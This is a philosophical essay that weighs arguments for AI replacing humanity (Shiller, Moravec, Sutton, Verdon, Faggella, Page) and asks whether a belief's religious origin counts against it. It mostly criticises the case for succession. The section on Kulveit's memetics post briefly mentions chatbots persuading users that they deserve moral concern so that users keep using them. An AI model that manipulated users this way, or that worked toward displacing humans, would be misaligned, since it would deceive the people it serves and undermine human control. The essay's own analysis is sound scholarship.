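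The argument depends mainly on its fourth premise, which Shiller calls the Future Beneficence Principle. He starts from the less controversial claim that we shouldn't make ourselves a bit better off if that lowers later generations' welfare by far more. A policy that warms the climate, for example, also affects who meets whom, and so which children people have. Most of those who suffer its effects would never have existed without it, and if their lives are worth living, it hasn't made them worse off. Yet most of us think the policy is wrong. Shiller infers that our reasons must concern how well off future people will be, whoever they are. If that gives us a reason to avoid the worse-off population, it should also give us a reason to choose the better-off one.

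He adds that nearly every policy with long-term effects does both harm and good. If only the harm counted, we could hardly do anything.

In Shiller's version of the argument, nobody alive would die any sooner, so it avoids the objection that better lives for some can't justify getting rid of others. A more serious problem is that his principle doesn't mention species, so it applies within humanity too. Suppose children in one country can expect much better lives than children in another, and the poorer country's land and fuel would support more people in the richer one. By the same reasoning, people in the poorer country should stop having children, which hardly anyone would accept.

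Shiller could reply that the poorer children can be helped, whereas perfecting humans would probably be harder than building better creatures from scratch. Nobody designed our bodies to be easy to repair, and even perfected humans would need farmland. But this reply implies that asking a people to die out is wrong because helping them would be easier than replacing them, which seems the wrong reason.

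The word "comparatively" is also a problem. Shiller says the case for replacement gets stronger if the artificial utopia lasts forever, because the benefits keep accumulating. Almost any harm to people now alive, including forced sterilization, is small compared with endless benefits. He mentions a right to reproductive autonomy, but that right isn't part of the principle, so someone who accepted the principle but not the right would have an argument for coercion.

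Shiller also considers the objection that imperfection gives life depth. He answers that designers could include whatever amount of difficulty is best, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced the right amount by chance. We don't teach children to manage money badly so that they will enjoy being solvent later. He replies to the objection that humans add to the world's diversity by saying that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that a few small human communities could stay. That last point is a large concession, because if such communities need very few resources, the argument supports a much smaller humanity rather than extinction.

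He admits that readers may find the conclusion so implausible that they treat the argument as a *reductio* showing that one of its premises must be false, and he invites them to say which one.

### Whether the successors would be conscious

Many sceptics would dispute the premise about consciousness. Shiller defends it only in a footnote, arguing that engineers are already reproducing some functions of neurons and that a machine that reproduced enough of them in the right structure would act as we do. We credit animals with experiences because they behave somewhat like us as a result of similar processes, and Shiller thinks we would face considerable pressure to do the same for such a machine.

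Verdon makes a bolder claim in notes on the physics behind e/acc, which he wrote under his pseudonym with another pseudonymous accelerationist (Jezos and bayeslord (2022), *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*). The notes describe consciousness as emerging once intelligence passes a certain threshold. They add that there is no need to worry about "zombie" intelligences, which are clever but feel nothing, because conscious ones will outcompete them. *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a post on LessWrong, identifies this as a central crux.

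The notes give no evidence that AI successors would be conscious. Competition rewards what a system does, and a chess program can beat every human player without, as far as anyone can tell, experiencing anything. If the successors were not conscious, replacing humans with them would be a disaster by Verdon's own standards, since he wants to preserve the light of consciousness.

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth challenges the assumption that computation is enough for consciousness. He argues that consciousness depends on our nature as living organisms. He thinks conscious AI is unlikely along current lines of development but becomes more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing. This objection is a bigger problem for Verdon, who wants to accelerate what is already happening, than for Shiller, who could wait for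 machines of the right kind.

Waiting might not help if we can never find out whether a machine is conscious, and Shiller considers it very reasonable to think we can't. Replacing humanity would then be a gamble. Suppose a world of conscious machines would be *b* times as good as the human one, a world of unconscious machines would be worth nothing, and the machines have a probability *p* of being conscious. Replacement has the higher expected value whenever *p* × *b* is greater than 1. If *b* is 100, a probability of just over 1 percent is enough, even though there is then almost a 99 percent chance that humanity will have died out and left a world worth nothing.

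Some people will take this as a reason not to use expected value for irreversible decisions. But even for someone who trusts the calculation, building the machines and keeping the humans until more is known is better than replacing them.

### Machines as our children

Moravec's argument is less about welfare than about family. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman*, an opinion piece by an opponent, quotes a 1989 article in which Moravec "cheerfully concludes that the human race is in its last century" and offers ideas for speeding things up. He called the machines "the children of our minds". In *Mind Children*, he compared humans to ageing parents who fade away while their children seek their fortunes. Put in steps, the argument is:

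1. Human life now changes mainly through culture, which people pass on by teaching, and very little through genes.
2. Intelligent machines will inherit our culture and develop it further.
3. So they will be our descendants in the sense that matters.
4. Good parents are glad when their children surpass and outlive them.
5. So we should be glad for the machines to take our place.

Parents accept that their children will outlive them because the parents are going to die anyway. They would feel differently if their children's growing up killed them. Parents also don't celebrate when one child displaces another, and humanity will presumably still have human children when the machines arrive.

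The fourth premise has a deeper difficulty. A parent's love is one of the clearest cases of caring for someone because they are yours, not because they are the best available. If that kind of partiality is legitimate, people may prefer human children to machines, and if it isn't, the fact that the machines are ours is no reason to favour them.

Sutton also calls AIs our offspring, but in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel he said we can choose whether to claim them and celebrate their achievements, or decide that they aren't us and be horrified. Patel answered that the Nazis were human too, and that we would still worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He thought responsible parents give their children good values, such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, without planning their careers. When Sutton asked whether there were any universal values, Patel said he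 didn't think so, but that this doesn't stop people from giving their children a good education. Patel seems to have the stronger argument, because the comparison with parents, taken seriously, is a reason to take great care over how AIs turn out.

In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues, more modestly, that creating such beings could make our own lives more meaningful, partly because it matters to us that human-like lives continue after we die. This also supports Shiller's argument, which depends on the last humans not despairing. Artificial offspring would probably console a physicist who wants someone to finish her work more than they would console a couple who want grandchildren. But Danaher's argument is a reason to create artificial offspring, which people could do without dying out.

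### The charge of speciesism

Page's accusation against Musk works best as support for the other arguments, because it is meant to block the reply that the successors wouldn't be human. It has two premises:

1. It is wrong to treat a being as inferior just because it is made of silicon and not carbon.
2. Someone who wants humans, and not conscious AIs, to inherit the future is doing that.

The word "speciesism" comes from the debate about animals. Peter Singer, the philosopher who popularized it in the 1970s, argued that equal suffering matters equally, whoever is suffering. Applied to AI, this makes the first premise hard to deny. If a machine could be in agony, its lack of cells would not excuse torturing it.

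The second premise is much weaker. Taking a pig's suffering seriously doesn't require putting pigs in charge of the farm. Equal consideration protects AIs that exist, but it doesn't give unbuilt AIs a claim to exist or any AI a claim to rule.

One can also prefer humans without believing that they are superior. In his essay "The Human Prejudice", the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better without us. He thought it would still be reasonable to side with the humans, out of loyalty.

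Shiller replies that attachments like this lead to familiar biases in favour of our own sex, race or subculture. On a podcast that Truthdig quotes, Verdon similarly grouped the preference for "team human" with our genetic preferences for family, tribe and nation, and remarked that nobody's team is guaranteed to win. But few people think it is a prejudice to love your own family. Loyalty becomes a prejudice when it leads people to wrong outsiders, and it isn't clear that declining to create a successor wrongs anybody. Declining would have to be wrong for some other reason, such as Shiller's principle about future generations.

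### The flame and the torch

Faggella's comparison of consciousness to a flame suggests this argument:

1. Consciousness, with the moral value that comes with it, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe.
2. Its worth does not depend on what carries it.
3. AI could spread it much further than humans can, and could reach forms of bliss and value that we can't imagine.
4. The best carrier should take over.
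5. So if AI is the best carrier, humanity should hand over to it.

Faggella also uses the word "potentia" for what he wants to pass on. Shapiro (2026), in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor*, takes it to mean something like the spark of life. Shapiro, who used to believe in succession, says Faggella concludes from it that humans have a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside.

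The torch metaphor doesn't support humans stepping aside, because one torch can light another and go on burning. The first three premises are reasons to create conscious AIs, and perhaps to send them to other stars, but not for people to disappear. Shiller's argument for human disappearance depends on resources being scarce, which is less plausible on Faggella's scale. A civilization that filled the galaxy would lose almost nothing by leaving one planet to humans. Faggella could answer that humans would try to hold the AIs back. That may be true, but it is an objection to humans being in charge, and they could give up control without disappearing.

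It is also unclear how anyone could recognize a worthy successor. If its values are beyond anything we could dream of, we couldn't tell an AI that had discovered something wonderful from one that had merely become very strange. A defender might point out that string quartets are valuable even though chimpanzees can't appreciate them, but that value gives chimpanzees no reason to give up their forests to humans.

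Samuel objects in Vox that value is always value *to* someone, not value from a cosmic vantage point, and that "we're valuable to us". Faggella could accept the general claim, because conscious AIs would be someone too. Her objection is stronger as a point about attachment. We don't love our friends for the amount of good experience they have, and we wouldn't trade one for a slightly happier stranger. This doesn't look like a mistake. Much of what makes human lives good consists of such attachments, so a theory that treats every carrier of value as replaceable by a better one leaves out some of what is valuable.

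The best reply is that attachments don't extend far into the future. Nobody is attached to any particular person who will be alive in the year 3000, because none of those people exists yet. So attachment may be a reason to protect people now living, and their children, but not a reason to preserve the species. Shiller makes use of this by having humanity decline gradually over many generations.

But a couple who want a baby aren't attached to a particular baby either, and not having one would still be a serious loss to them. Each later generation will presumably want children too, so there may never be one that could stop having them without losing much. This makes it harder to believe Shiller's premise that extinction would do very little harm to the people then alive, though it doesn't show that humans must last forever.

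### Succession as inevitable

Sutton gave Patel a four-step argument that succession is coming whether we like it or not. In a talk on 10 February 2026, Sutton (2026), in *The future of AI*, he added the part about welcoming it. Together they make this:

1. No government or organization can decide for humanity as a whole, and there is no consensus about how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
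3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.
5. So succession to AI, or to humans augmented by AI, is inevitable.
6. It is also the next big step in the development of the universe.
7. So we should embrace it with courage and pride.

The sixth step draws on Sutton's view that the universe has gone through great stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, and planets gave rise to life. Living things make copies of themselves without knowing how they work, so people can have intelligent children without understanding intelligence. He thinks we are now entering an age of design, in which we make minds that we do understand and can therefore change, and those minds will design others.

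This doesn't describe present AI systems well. Developers train them on enormous amounts of data and often can't explain what the systems have learned. The description is also hard to reconcile with the same talk's prediction that future AI will keep learning from its own experience, because the more a mind learns for itself, the less its makers will have designed.

The first step is true but doesn't establish enough, because countries can agree to stop one thing without agreeing on how to run the world. For example, every member of the United Nations has joined the treaty that phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Advanced AI would be much harder to stop because it is worth far more money, but that doesn't make stopping it impossible. The fourth step fits the history of humans and other animals quite well, but it fits the history of human politics rather badly because the cleverest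 people seldom rule. Sutton can reply that the gap in intelligence between AI and people will be far larger, but a very intelligent system might still have no interest in power.

When builders of AI call it inevitable, they are partly predicting their own behaviour. The lab employee who spoke to Teslo said superintelligence was something "we cannot stop at this point". Teslo was struck that someone building it could talk as though somebody else had already settled the matter. If enough engineers believe the work will go on without them, they will keep doing it and so make the prediction come true.

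Even if succession really is inevitable, it doesn't follow that we should welcome it. Everyone's death is inevitable, but doctors still treat patients. If we can't prevent something, we have no duty to prevent it, but we may still have reason to delay it or grieve over it. Inevitability also leaves open what kind of AI will succeed us and what will happen to the people alive at the time.

Sutton accepts part of this. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly and that he was trying to be realistic. Patel compared succession to the Russian Revolution, before which someone could reasonably think the tsar was ruining the country and still want to know what sort of change was being proposed. Sutton agreed that we should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled to have things go our way because we were here first.

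So his reason for pride has to come from the sixth step. But it isn't obvious why a new stage of the universe must be good, since the collapse of a star into a black hole is also a major transition.

Sutton has other reasons that don't involve the universe. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he thinks it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. He also says many calls for safety are really calls for centralized control, which tends to become authoritarian and hinders cooperation, "the source of all that is good in the world" (NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*). And he thinks humanity's record is poor enough to make change worth trying.

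These considerations are serious, but they support freedom for AIs and the dispersal of power rather than our replacement. They also conflict with his forecast. If the most intelligent things keep gaining resources and power, they could become the kind of unaccountable authority he fears. He told Patel that change should be voluntary, but if succession is inevitable, it will happen whether people agree to it or not.

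### The will of the universe

Verdon relies on physics where Sutton relies on politics and competition. Two terms are necessary here. Free energy is energy that can still do work, and entropy measures, roughly, how far energy has spread out and become useless. The argument in the notes runs:

1. Physics favours futures in which matter captures more free energy and turns it into entropy.
2. Life is good at this, intelligent life is better, and a civilization with free markets is better still.
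3. So the universe tends towards larger and smarter civilizations.
4. We should follow this "will of the universe" and speed it up.
5. Most free energy lies beyond the solar system, and biological bodies are badly suited to going there.
6. So we should work to move intelligence and consciousness onto other materials as fast as possible.

The movement's public statements vary on what this means for people. One issue of its newsletter calls human flourishing a core value, and Tan has denied that e/acc means replacing humans with robots. But Verdon, when asked, said the consciousness he wants to preserve doesn't have to be human. His argument neither requires human extinction nor gives a reason to avoid it.

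The first premise comes from the physicist Jeremy England's hypothesis of dissipative adaptation, which *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* identifies as the core of the movement's thinking. The hypothesis says that matter with energy flowing through it can settle into arrangements that are good at absorbing and releasing that energy. The mathematics behind it includes results like this one:

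P(forward) / P(reverse) = e^(Q/kT)

Here Q is the heat that a process releases into surroundings at temperature T, and k is a constant of nature. The more heat a process releases, the less likely it is to run backwards, which is why ash doesn't turn back into a log.

But the equation compares a process only with its own reversal. It does not rank all possible futures by how much energy they use, or show that the highest-ranked ones are intelligent. A forest fire, for example, turns stored energy into heat much faster than the animals in the forest do, but it is not more advanced than they are.

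Even if a tendency in nature is real, it doesn't follow that we should go along with it. A reader made this point in a comment on the notes, using the example of a doctor who could treat your mother's cancer but refuses because, he says, it is the will of the universe that her body should return its nitrogen and phosphorus to the soil. He may be right about what would happen to her body, but that doesn't justify letting her die.

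Verdon's side can answer that fighting a law of physics is pointless. But a tendency that strong doesn't need our help. If it is weak enough for our efforts to matter, we can choose to help or oppose it, and we need a reason other than the tendency itself. The obvious reason is that consciousness is good and more of it would be better. That is a respectable reason, but it is Faggella's, and the physics adds only advice on how to act on it.

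### Sorting the premises

A premise has an eschatological form if it implies that history as a whole has a direction, that the outcome is fixed, that our task is to help bring it about, or that the value of things must be judged from a cosmic standpoint. This form doesn't make a premise false, and whether it gives us a reason to doubt the premise is a separate question.

Shiller's argument needs no premise of this kind, and he has no theory of where history is going. He thinks advanced AI is likely this century, but his conclusion applies only if it arrives. He also assumes that we could refuse to be replaced, since otherwise there would be no point in urging us to choose it. His article ends with a "genuine utopia on Earth" and the hope that we will have "the grace to step out of the way", which sounds like a sermon, but the argument would be just as strong without these phrases.

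Shiller refuses to favour humans and compares lives by how well they go for those who live them. This is the impartiality that the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick described as "the point of view of the universe", from which nobody's good counts for more than anyone else's. Sutton uses the same phrase to rank stages of the cosmos, so Shiller's impartiality does not commit him to Sutton's cosmic standpoint.

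Without the marked premises, Sutton's argument still includes a forecast and some good reasons to be kind to AIs and wary of central control, but no reason to be proud of being replaced. Verdon is left with even less, only the claims that consciousness could exist in other materials and that markets often work better than planners. Many people who want humanity to survive would agree with both.

Faggella's and Moravec's arguments are partly eschatological. Faggella needs the cosmic standpoint to make human attachments look parochial, but not to claim that consciousness matters whatever carries it. Moravec's comparison of AI successors to children is not eschatological, but his confidence that humanity is in its last century is, and so is his wish to help the process along. Page's charge of speciesism is familiar from animal ethics, but he combined it with the eschatological claim that digital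 life is the next step in cosmic evolution.

| Argument | Premises with an eschatological shape | Premises without one |
|---|---|---|
| Shiller | None | Artificial minds could be conscious. Their lives could be better than ours and use fewer resources. We should benefit future generations when it costs us little. Humanity could die out at a low cost. |
| Page | Digital life is the next step in cosmic evolution (direction). | It is wrong to treat a being as inferior because of what it is made of. |
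| Moravec | Humanity is in its last century (fixed outcome). We should help the process along (assistance). | Machines will inherit our culture. Good parents are glad when their children surpass them. |
| Faggella | Questions about humanity's future are cosmic questions (standpoint). We should create a superior species and step aside (assistance). | Consciousness matters whatever carries it. AI could spread it further than we can. |
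| Sutton | Succession is inevitable (fixed outcome). It is the next great stage of the universe (direction, standpoint). We should embrace it (assistance). | Nobody can decide for all of humanity. Researchers will build superintelligence. Intelligence brings power. AIs should not be slaves. |
| Verdon | The universe tends towards greater intelligence (direction). We should follow its will and speed it up (assistance, standpoint). | Consciousness could exist in other materials. Biological bodies are badly suited to space. Markets adapt better than planners. |

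## Whether a religious origin counts against a belief

Faggella, Sutton and Verdon each rely on at least one premise that resembles religious teaching about the last things. Critics often infer from this resemblance that the belief came from religion and that a secular person should therefore give it up. They need evidence that the belief did come from religion and a reason to think its origin counts against it. The historical evidence is mixed. Philosophers have studied whether a belief's origin counts against it mostly in connection with morality and the existence of God.

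### The genetic fallacy

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false by its origin alone. Johannes Kepler believed that the planets circle the sun partly because he saw the sun as an image of God the Father. He was right that they do, and an astronomer who does not share his theology can check his laws against the observations he used.

Srinivasan (2019), in *Genealogy, Epistemology and Worldmaking*, traces the term "genetic fallacy" to a 1934 book by the American philosophers Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel. Four years later, the German philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach argued in a book of his own that how someone arrived at a theory is a separate question from what justifies it. He seems to have been responding to the Nazis, who were condemning theories, including his, for their "Jewish origin". He wrote the book in Istanbul after losing his post in Berlin.

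People argued from the origins of beliefs long before this kind of argument had a name. The Greek philosopher Xenophanes, born in the sixth century BCE, remarked that if horses and cattle could draw, they would draw gods that looked like horses and cattle. He implied that the Greeks had done the same. That would explain why they pictured their gods as Greeks, but it doesn't show that the gods looked any different.

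*Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives a modern example, the suggestion that Karl Marx developed his views on alienation because he had an agonizing skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if the diagnosis is right, anyone who wants to reject what Marx said about alienation has to find fault with his reasons. Likewise, if a biographer discovered that Moravec got the idea of bringing back the dead from a sermon, we would know no more about whether a computer could do it.

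### When origins do matter

Xenophanes still seems to have a point, and Kahane explains why. If someone decides what to believe by flipping a coin, her belief has no connection with the truth, and she should give it up once she realizes this. Kahane calls such a process "off track". Most of the processes he has in mind are less random, such as vanity, self-interest, or the devotion of a mother who would admire whatever her son did.

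Learning that a belief came from an unreliable source is like learning that a thermometer is stuck at 20 degrees. Someone who relied on the thermometer loses her reason to think that the room is at 20 degrees, but she doesn't gain a reason to think that it is warmer or colder.

A debunking argument applies this to a belief:

1. Some factor explains why a person holds the belief.
2. That factor would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
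3. So the person is not justified in holding it.

Korman, in *Debunking arguments*, finds philosophers arguing in this way about colour, mathematics, free will, time and a dozen other subjects, including religion.

The causal claim is harder to establish than it looks, because every belief has irrelevant causes. If Einstein had been more musical, he might never have taken up physics or come to believe in relativity, but that is no objection to relativity. Kahane says that the irrelevant factor has to explain the belief so fully that nothing connected with the truth helps explain it. The factor also has to explain why the person holds the belief now, since someone may first accept an idea out of hope and later find good reasons for it. But the person may also have chosen those reasons out of hope, in which case they don't help.

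Even a successful debunking argument shows only that a person isn't justified in holding a belief. It doesn't show that the belief is false or that the opposite belief is any better, and there may be an equally embarrassing explanation of why other people hold that one.

Debunking is most powerful against beliefs for which people can give no further reasons. Anyone can examine the evidence for a forecast about computers, so the forecaster's motives soon stop mattering. But people who disagree about what is ultimately valuable often reach a point where each can only report how things seem to them. If a critic can explain away one person's impression, that person may have no other support for the belief.

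### Freud on wishes

In 1927 Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, made what is probably the best-known argument of this kind about religion. He called religious doctrines illusions, by which he meant beliefs that people hold largely because they wish them to be true. He was careful to say that an illusion need not be false. A poor girl may be under the illusion that a prince will come for her, and it is possible that one will. The alchemists were under an illusion when they hoped to turn other metals into gold, yet Freud noted that chemists of his own day no longer ruled it out. (Physicists have since done it, in minute amounts and at great expense.)

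Freud wrote that it would be very nice if there were a kindly providence, a moral order and a life after death, but he found it odd that these religious beliefs match our wishes so exactly. He thought it would be odder still if our ignorant ancestors had solved such hard problems.

Uploading fits this description very well. People want to escape death and to get back those they have lost, and Moravec and Kurzweil offer hope of both. Laakasuo's group found that people who are more anxious about death tend to approve more of uploading, as Freud would have expected, though people can approve of a procedure without believing that it works.

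Successionism is harder to explain as a wish, because most people do not wish for human extinction. A Freudian could suggest a wish to be important or to be on the winning side. But if we can find a wish behind both the belief that we will live forever and the belief that we should die out, finding one tells us very little about whether either belief is true.

Wishes do not always lead people away from the truth. People wanted to fly for thousands of years, and this had no bearing on whether flight was possible. But the wish led the Wright brothers to build a wind tunnel, whose results did depend on the facts. Whether a wish misleads someone depends on whether they go on to test anything.

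### A worked example

A numerical example helps show how much a debunking argument can weaken the case for a belief. Suppose someone who has thought about uploading gives a probability of 0.2 to the claim that it preserves the person. She then learns that the experts believe the claim. She thinks the probability that they would believe it is 0.8 if it is true and 0.2 if it is false, so their belief is four times as likely if the claim is true.

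Imagine a thousand questions like this one. In 200 of them the claim is true, and the experts believe it in 160 of those. In the other 800 it is false, and the experts believe it in 160 of those as well. So when the experts believe a claim, it is true half the time:

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.5

Her probability should rise from 0.2 to 0.5.

Now suppose she learns that the experts are desperate not to die, and that hope would lead them to believe the claim just as often if it were false. They would then believe 640 of the 800 false claims, along with 160 true ones. Only one in five of the claims they believe would be true, so her probability goes back to 0.2.

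| Chance the experts would believe it if it were false | Her probability after learning that they believe it |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 |

Her credence falls no lower than 0.2, because she has only stopped counting the experts' opinion as evidence. To go lower, she would have to think the experts are more likely to believe the claim when it is false than when it is true, and hope alone wouldn't have that effect. Critics who call uploading "just religion" have shown at most that the enthusiasts' confidence is not evidence for it, though they often sound as if they had shown it to be impossible.

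The middle row is probably the most realistic. Most experts are at least somewhat afraid of dying, but not so afraid that arguments make no difference to them, so their bias calls for only a partial correction.

All this assumes that she reached her original 0.2 without relying on the experts or on her own hopes. If her hopes did influence it, she has to reconsider that number as well, and she can't use this calculation to find a replacement.

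### The argument against successionism

A debunking argument against successionism would run:

1. Religious hopes caused the belief that AI should take humanity's place.
2. Those hopes would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. The believer has no independent support for it.
4. So the believer is not justified in holding it.

The causal premise is weak as a claim about successionists in general. Butler got the idea of machine successors from Darwin. The debunker has to explain why successionists approve of them, and that approval might owe more to religion. But the evidence of religious influence is good only for the few writers who expect the whole universe to wake up, and even for them it doesn't show that religion was the only influence. Kahane describes the historical explanations that Nietzsche and Peter Singer offer for other people's moral beliefs as "at best sketchy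 speculations", and nobody has given a fuller one for successionism.

Knowing more about individual believers would help show whether their beliefs have a religious origin. The company researcher whom Samuel met on the balcony said that the human spirit would live on in the AIs. This could be a religious hope in new words, something he read online, or something he thought of while talking to her.

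The premise that religious hopes don't track the truth will seem obvious to an atheist, but a Christian can't accept it so easily. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid thought we should trust the beliefs that come to us naturally, and Kahane agrees that this would be rational if a wise and benevolent God had designed us. A theologian such as Herzfeld believes the hope for resurrection is well founded. She could object when people place that hope in machines instead of God, but she would then be objecting to where they place it, not to its being religious.

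So this debunking argument suits secular critics better than religious ones. Löwith's charge against belief in progress is a little different. He called the belief illegitimate because its believers had dropped the faith that once supported it, and Christians can make that complaint without casting doubt on faith.

The premise about independent support matters most. Bringsjord (2011) defends a similar premise about the singularity. He calls people who believe in the singularity fideists, meaning that they believe on faith rather than for reasons. He grants that some serious thinkers, such as Søren Kierkegaard, have been fideists about Christianity, but doubts that anyone should take fideism seriously in science and engineering. He refers to the Letter to the Hebrews, which describes faith as confidence about things that people hope for and can't see.

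This charge was more plausible in 2011, when forecasts of machines surpassing people had to rely mainly on extrapolation. Anyone can now compare such forecasts with what new AI systems do. Besides, someone who believes something because of a bad argument is not a fideist. I. J. Good gave reasons for expecting an intelligence explosion, and someone who finds them unconvincing can say where they fail.

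The same is true of successionism. Shiller's argument has premises about consciousness, welfare and resources, and a reader can assess them without knowing anything about the Book of Revelation. The debunking argument therefore doesn't apply to anyone who holds the view for his reasons. It does apply to a successionist whose only basis for the view is a strong feeling that the universe is moving toward some goal and that it would be wrong to interfere.

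### Srinivasan's doubts

Srinivasan, a philosopher at Oxford, doubts that debunking arguments can achieve even this much against someone who hasn't already lost confidence. She thinks the debunker's most promising argument is that knowledge requires safe belief. A belief is safe if the method that produced it could not easily have produced a false one. A belief formed by wishful thinking is unsafe even when it happens to be true.

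It is hard to decide which method someone used. Her example is a critic who dismisses her feminism as left-wing indoctrination, on the grounds that a different education would have given her different views. She replies that she doesn't simply believe what she was taught, but reflects on women's experience with the help of feminist theory. The critic will say that only a feminist would consider this a better method. Neither can describe the method without assuming something about whether feminism is true.

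A critic and a successionist such as Faggella could reach the same impasse. The critic would say that Faggella is repeating the hopes of a Christian culture, and Faggella would say that he is thinking carefully about the value of consciousness. Which description seems right depends largely on how good one finds his arguments.

In the worked example, the disagreement is over the second number, the chance that the experts would believe functionalism if it were false. Someone who finds functionalism convincing will suppose that the experts were responding to good arguments and put this chance at 0.2. Someone who finds it absurd will suspect that hope swayed them and put it at 0.8. The arithmetic is correct with either number, so checking it won't resolve the disagreement.

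Other evidence could help a little in judging whether hope explains the belief. Hope would be a poor explanation if philosophers who would hate to be uploaded were about as likely as those who long for it to think that uploading preserves the person. It would be a better explanation if nearly all the believers wanted to live forever.

Srinivasan also objects that the debunker's reasoning undermines itself, because people come to believe principles about knowledge in particular times and places too. She points out that someone who trained in philosophy at Oxford in recent years is much more likely to believe that knowledge must be safe. If such a history is enough to discredit a belief, it also discredits one of the debunker's own premises.

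Her objection is strongest against anyone who says that a belief is suspect merely because we would not hold it if history had gone differently. It is less of a problem for the narrower claim that a specific hope would have produced a specific belief regardless of the facts. Such a belief would be unreliable in the same way as a stuck thermometer, and we can see that without a theory of knowledge.

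But Srinivasan doesn't think that people can learn the history of their beliefs and carry on as before. Anyone who keeps a belief after learning how easily they might have held the opposite one must think their background was lucky. Srinivasan calls this genealogical luck. In science, claiming such luck is no great embarrassment. William Paley, who argued that God had designed living things, died four years before Darwin was born, and we can be fairly confident that Darwin's evidence would have changed his mind. But in morality and religion, people with the same information go on disagreeing, and claiming to be the lucky one can sound arrogant.

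A convinced successionist must believe he has been lucky enough to see a truth that nearly everyone who ever lived would have rejected with horror. He could be right, since the first people to condemn slavery outright were also badly outnumbered, but such wide disagreement is a good reason for him to be less sure.

The history of a belief can also show what effects the belief has and whose interests it serves, whether or not it is true. Srinivasan cites the historian Samuel Moyn, who argues that talk of human rights has helped make Western intervention abroad look legitimate. He could be right even if everyone has human rights. One can likewise ask what the people who build AI gain from believing that it would be fine for AI to replace us.

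### Kulveit's explanation and its critics

*The Memetics of AI Successionism*, which the AI researcher Jan Kulveit published online in 2025, takes up this question. Memetics treats ideas as spreading or dying out somewhat as genes do. Kulveit says at the start that he is setting aside whether successionist ideas are true and asking only why they might spread.

He begins his explanation with people who know the arguments that advanced AI could be catastrophic but are working to bring it about sooner. This is uncomfortable because almost everyone wants to see themselves as the hero. The thought that machines will make one's skills obsolete is also sad, and the thought that everyone might die is frightening. Both are hard to reconcile with the past few centuries, in which technology has mostly made life better. People also like to be on the winning side.

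An idea that relieves all these tensions at once has a good chance of catching on. It would let AI builders believe that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Successionism does this by treating AI as humanity's worthy heir, which lets them see the catastrophe as an achievement.

Kulveit thinks that people build the case for AI succession from existing ideas. Some of these make the loss of humanity seem less bad, as when Faggella wrote that "dumb apes forever" would be a poor ending for life on earth. Others come from campaigns against racism and cruelty to animals, and make it easy to describe a preference for humans as bigotry. Kulveit adds that chatbots may spread gentler versions of these ideas, since users find it harder to abandon a chatbot that has persuaded them it deserves moral concern.

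This explanation competes with the religious one as well as adding to it. If AI builders adopt successionism to feel better about their work, they would have a motive for it even in a culture without an eschatology, though they would draw on different ideas.

Several people who commented on the post thought Kulveit's argument proved too much. One argued that explaining beliefs by the tensions they relieve, without considering that people may have reasoned their way to them, risks undermining almost all belief. The commenter noted that one could explain the fear of AI the same way. The economist Tyler Cowen has suggested that people who fear AI enjoy feeling that they know a momentous secret. That may be true of some of them, but it is no reason to dismiss the danger.

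Another commenter called it bad form to explain opponents' beliefs psychologically before answering their arguments, and said that a very similar post could have been written about AI safety instead of successionism. Someone else doubted that successionist beliefs come from a need to relieve fear or sadness, arguing that most successionists have never felt these emotions about AI succession because they always assumed that progress is good.

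Kulveit replied that he had never claimed that ideas generally spread by relieving tension. Many spread because they are useful, like the rule that drivers stop at a red light. He argued that successionism doesn't help anyone predict what they will observe, make things or cooperate, so its success needs another explanation. He mostly rejected the obvious one, that people find the arguments convincing. He said questions about ultimate value and the far future are so hard that a clever person can produce profound-sounding reasons for practically any answer, so people without much philosophical discipline will tend to find reasons for what they already wanted to believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the kinds of successionism he had described, and that those who look at the arguments find plain mistakes. He agreed that the spread of worries about AI risk was also a strange case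 worth studying.

Kulveit's reply answers the charge that he has undermined all belief, because it gives a reason to treat successionism differently from a belief about traffic lights. But he suspects that tension explains belief in successionism because he thinks the arguments for it are bad. Someone who thought Shiller's argument was good would not need the explanation. This is the circle Srinivasan describes, and the way out is to examine the arguments, as Kulveit begins to do in an appendix.

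The psychological part, at least, is testable. Kulveit expects the tension to be strongest among people closest to developing advanced AI. If he is right, successionism should be more common among AI builders who take the risks seriously than among equally well-informed people in other jobs. Nobody seems to have checked. One commenter who was sympathetic to AI successors said he did not work in AI and so was not under the pressures Kulveit describes. He is only one person, but he is a reminder that the explanation can't cover everybody.

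### The symmetry objection

Successionists can reply to critics who hold the religious origins of their view against it that the belief in equal human dignity has religious origins too. In Genesis, God makes humans in his own image, and Paul told the Galatians that in Christ there is neither slave nor free. If a religious origin is enough to discredit the hope for machine successors, it should also discredit their critics' objection that every human life matters.

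Singer suggested that we may think as we do about abortion, suicide and euthanasia because Christianity dominated our society for two thousand years. Kahane notes that Nietzsche would have said the same about Singer's own utilitarianism, the view that we should do whatever produces the most well-being, counting everyone's equally. Nietzsche saw this concern for everyone as a leftover of Christian morality, which he traced to the resentment of the weak. By that standard, Page's complaint about speciesism and Shiller's refusal to favour humans would be leftovers too.

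Freud noticed a similar danger. After calling religious doctrines illusions, he asked whether the assumptions behind our political institutions might be illusions too, and even whether our confidence in scientific reasoning had any better foundation. He then limited himself to religion, saying he couldn't undertake so large an inquiry.

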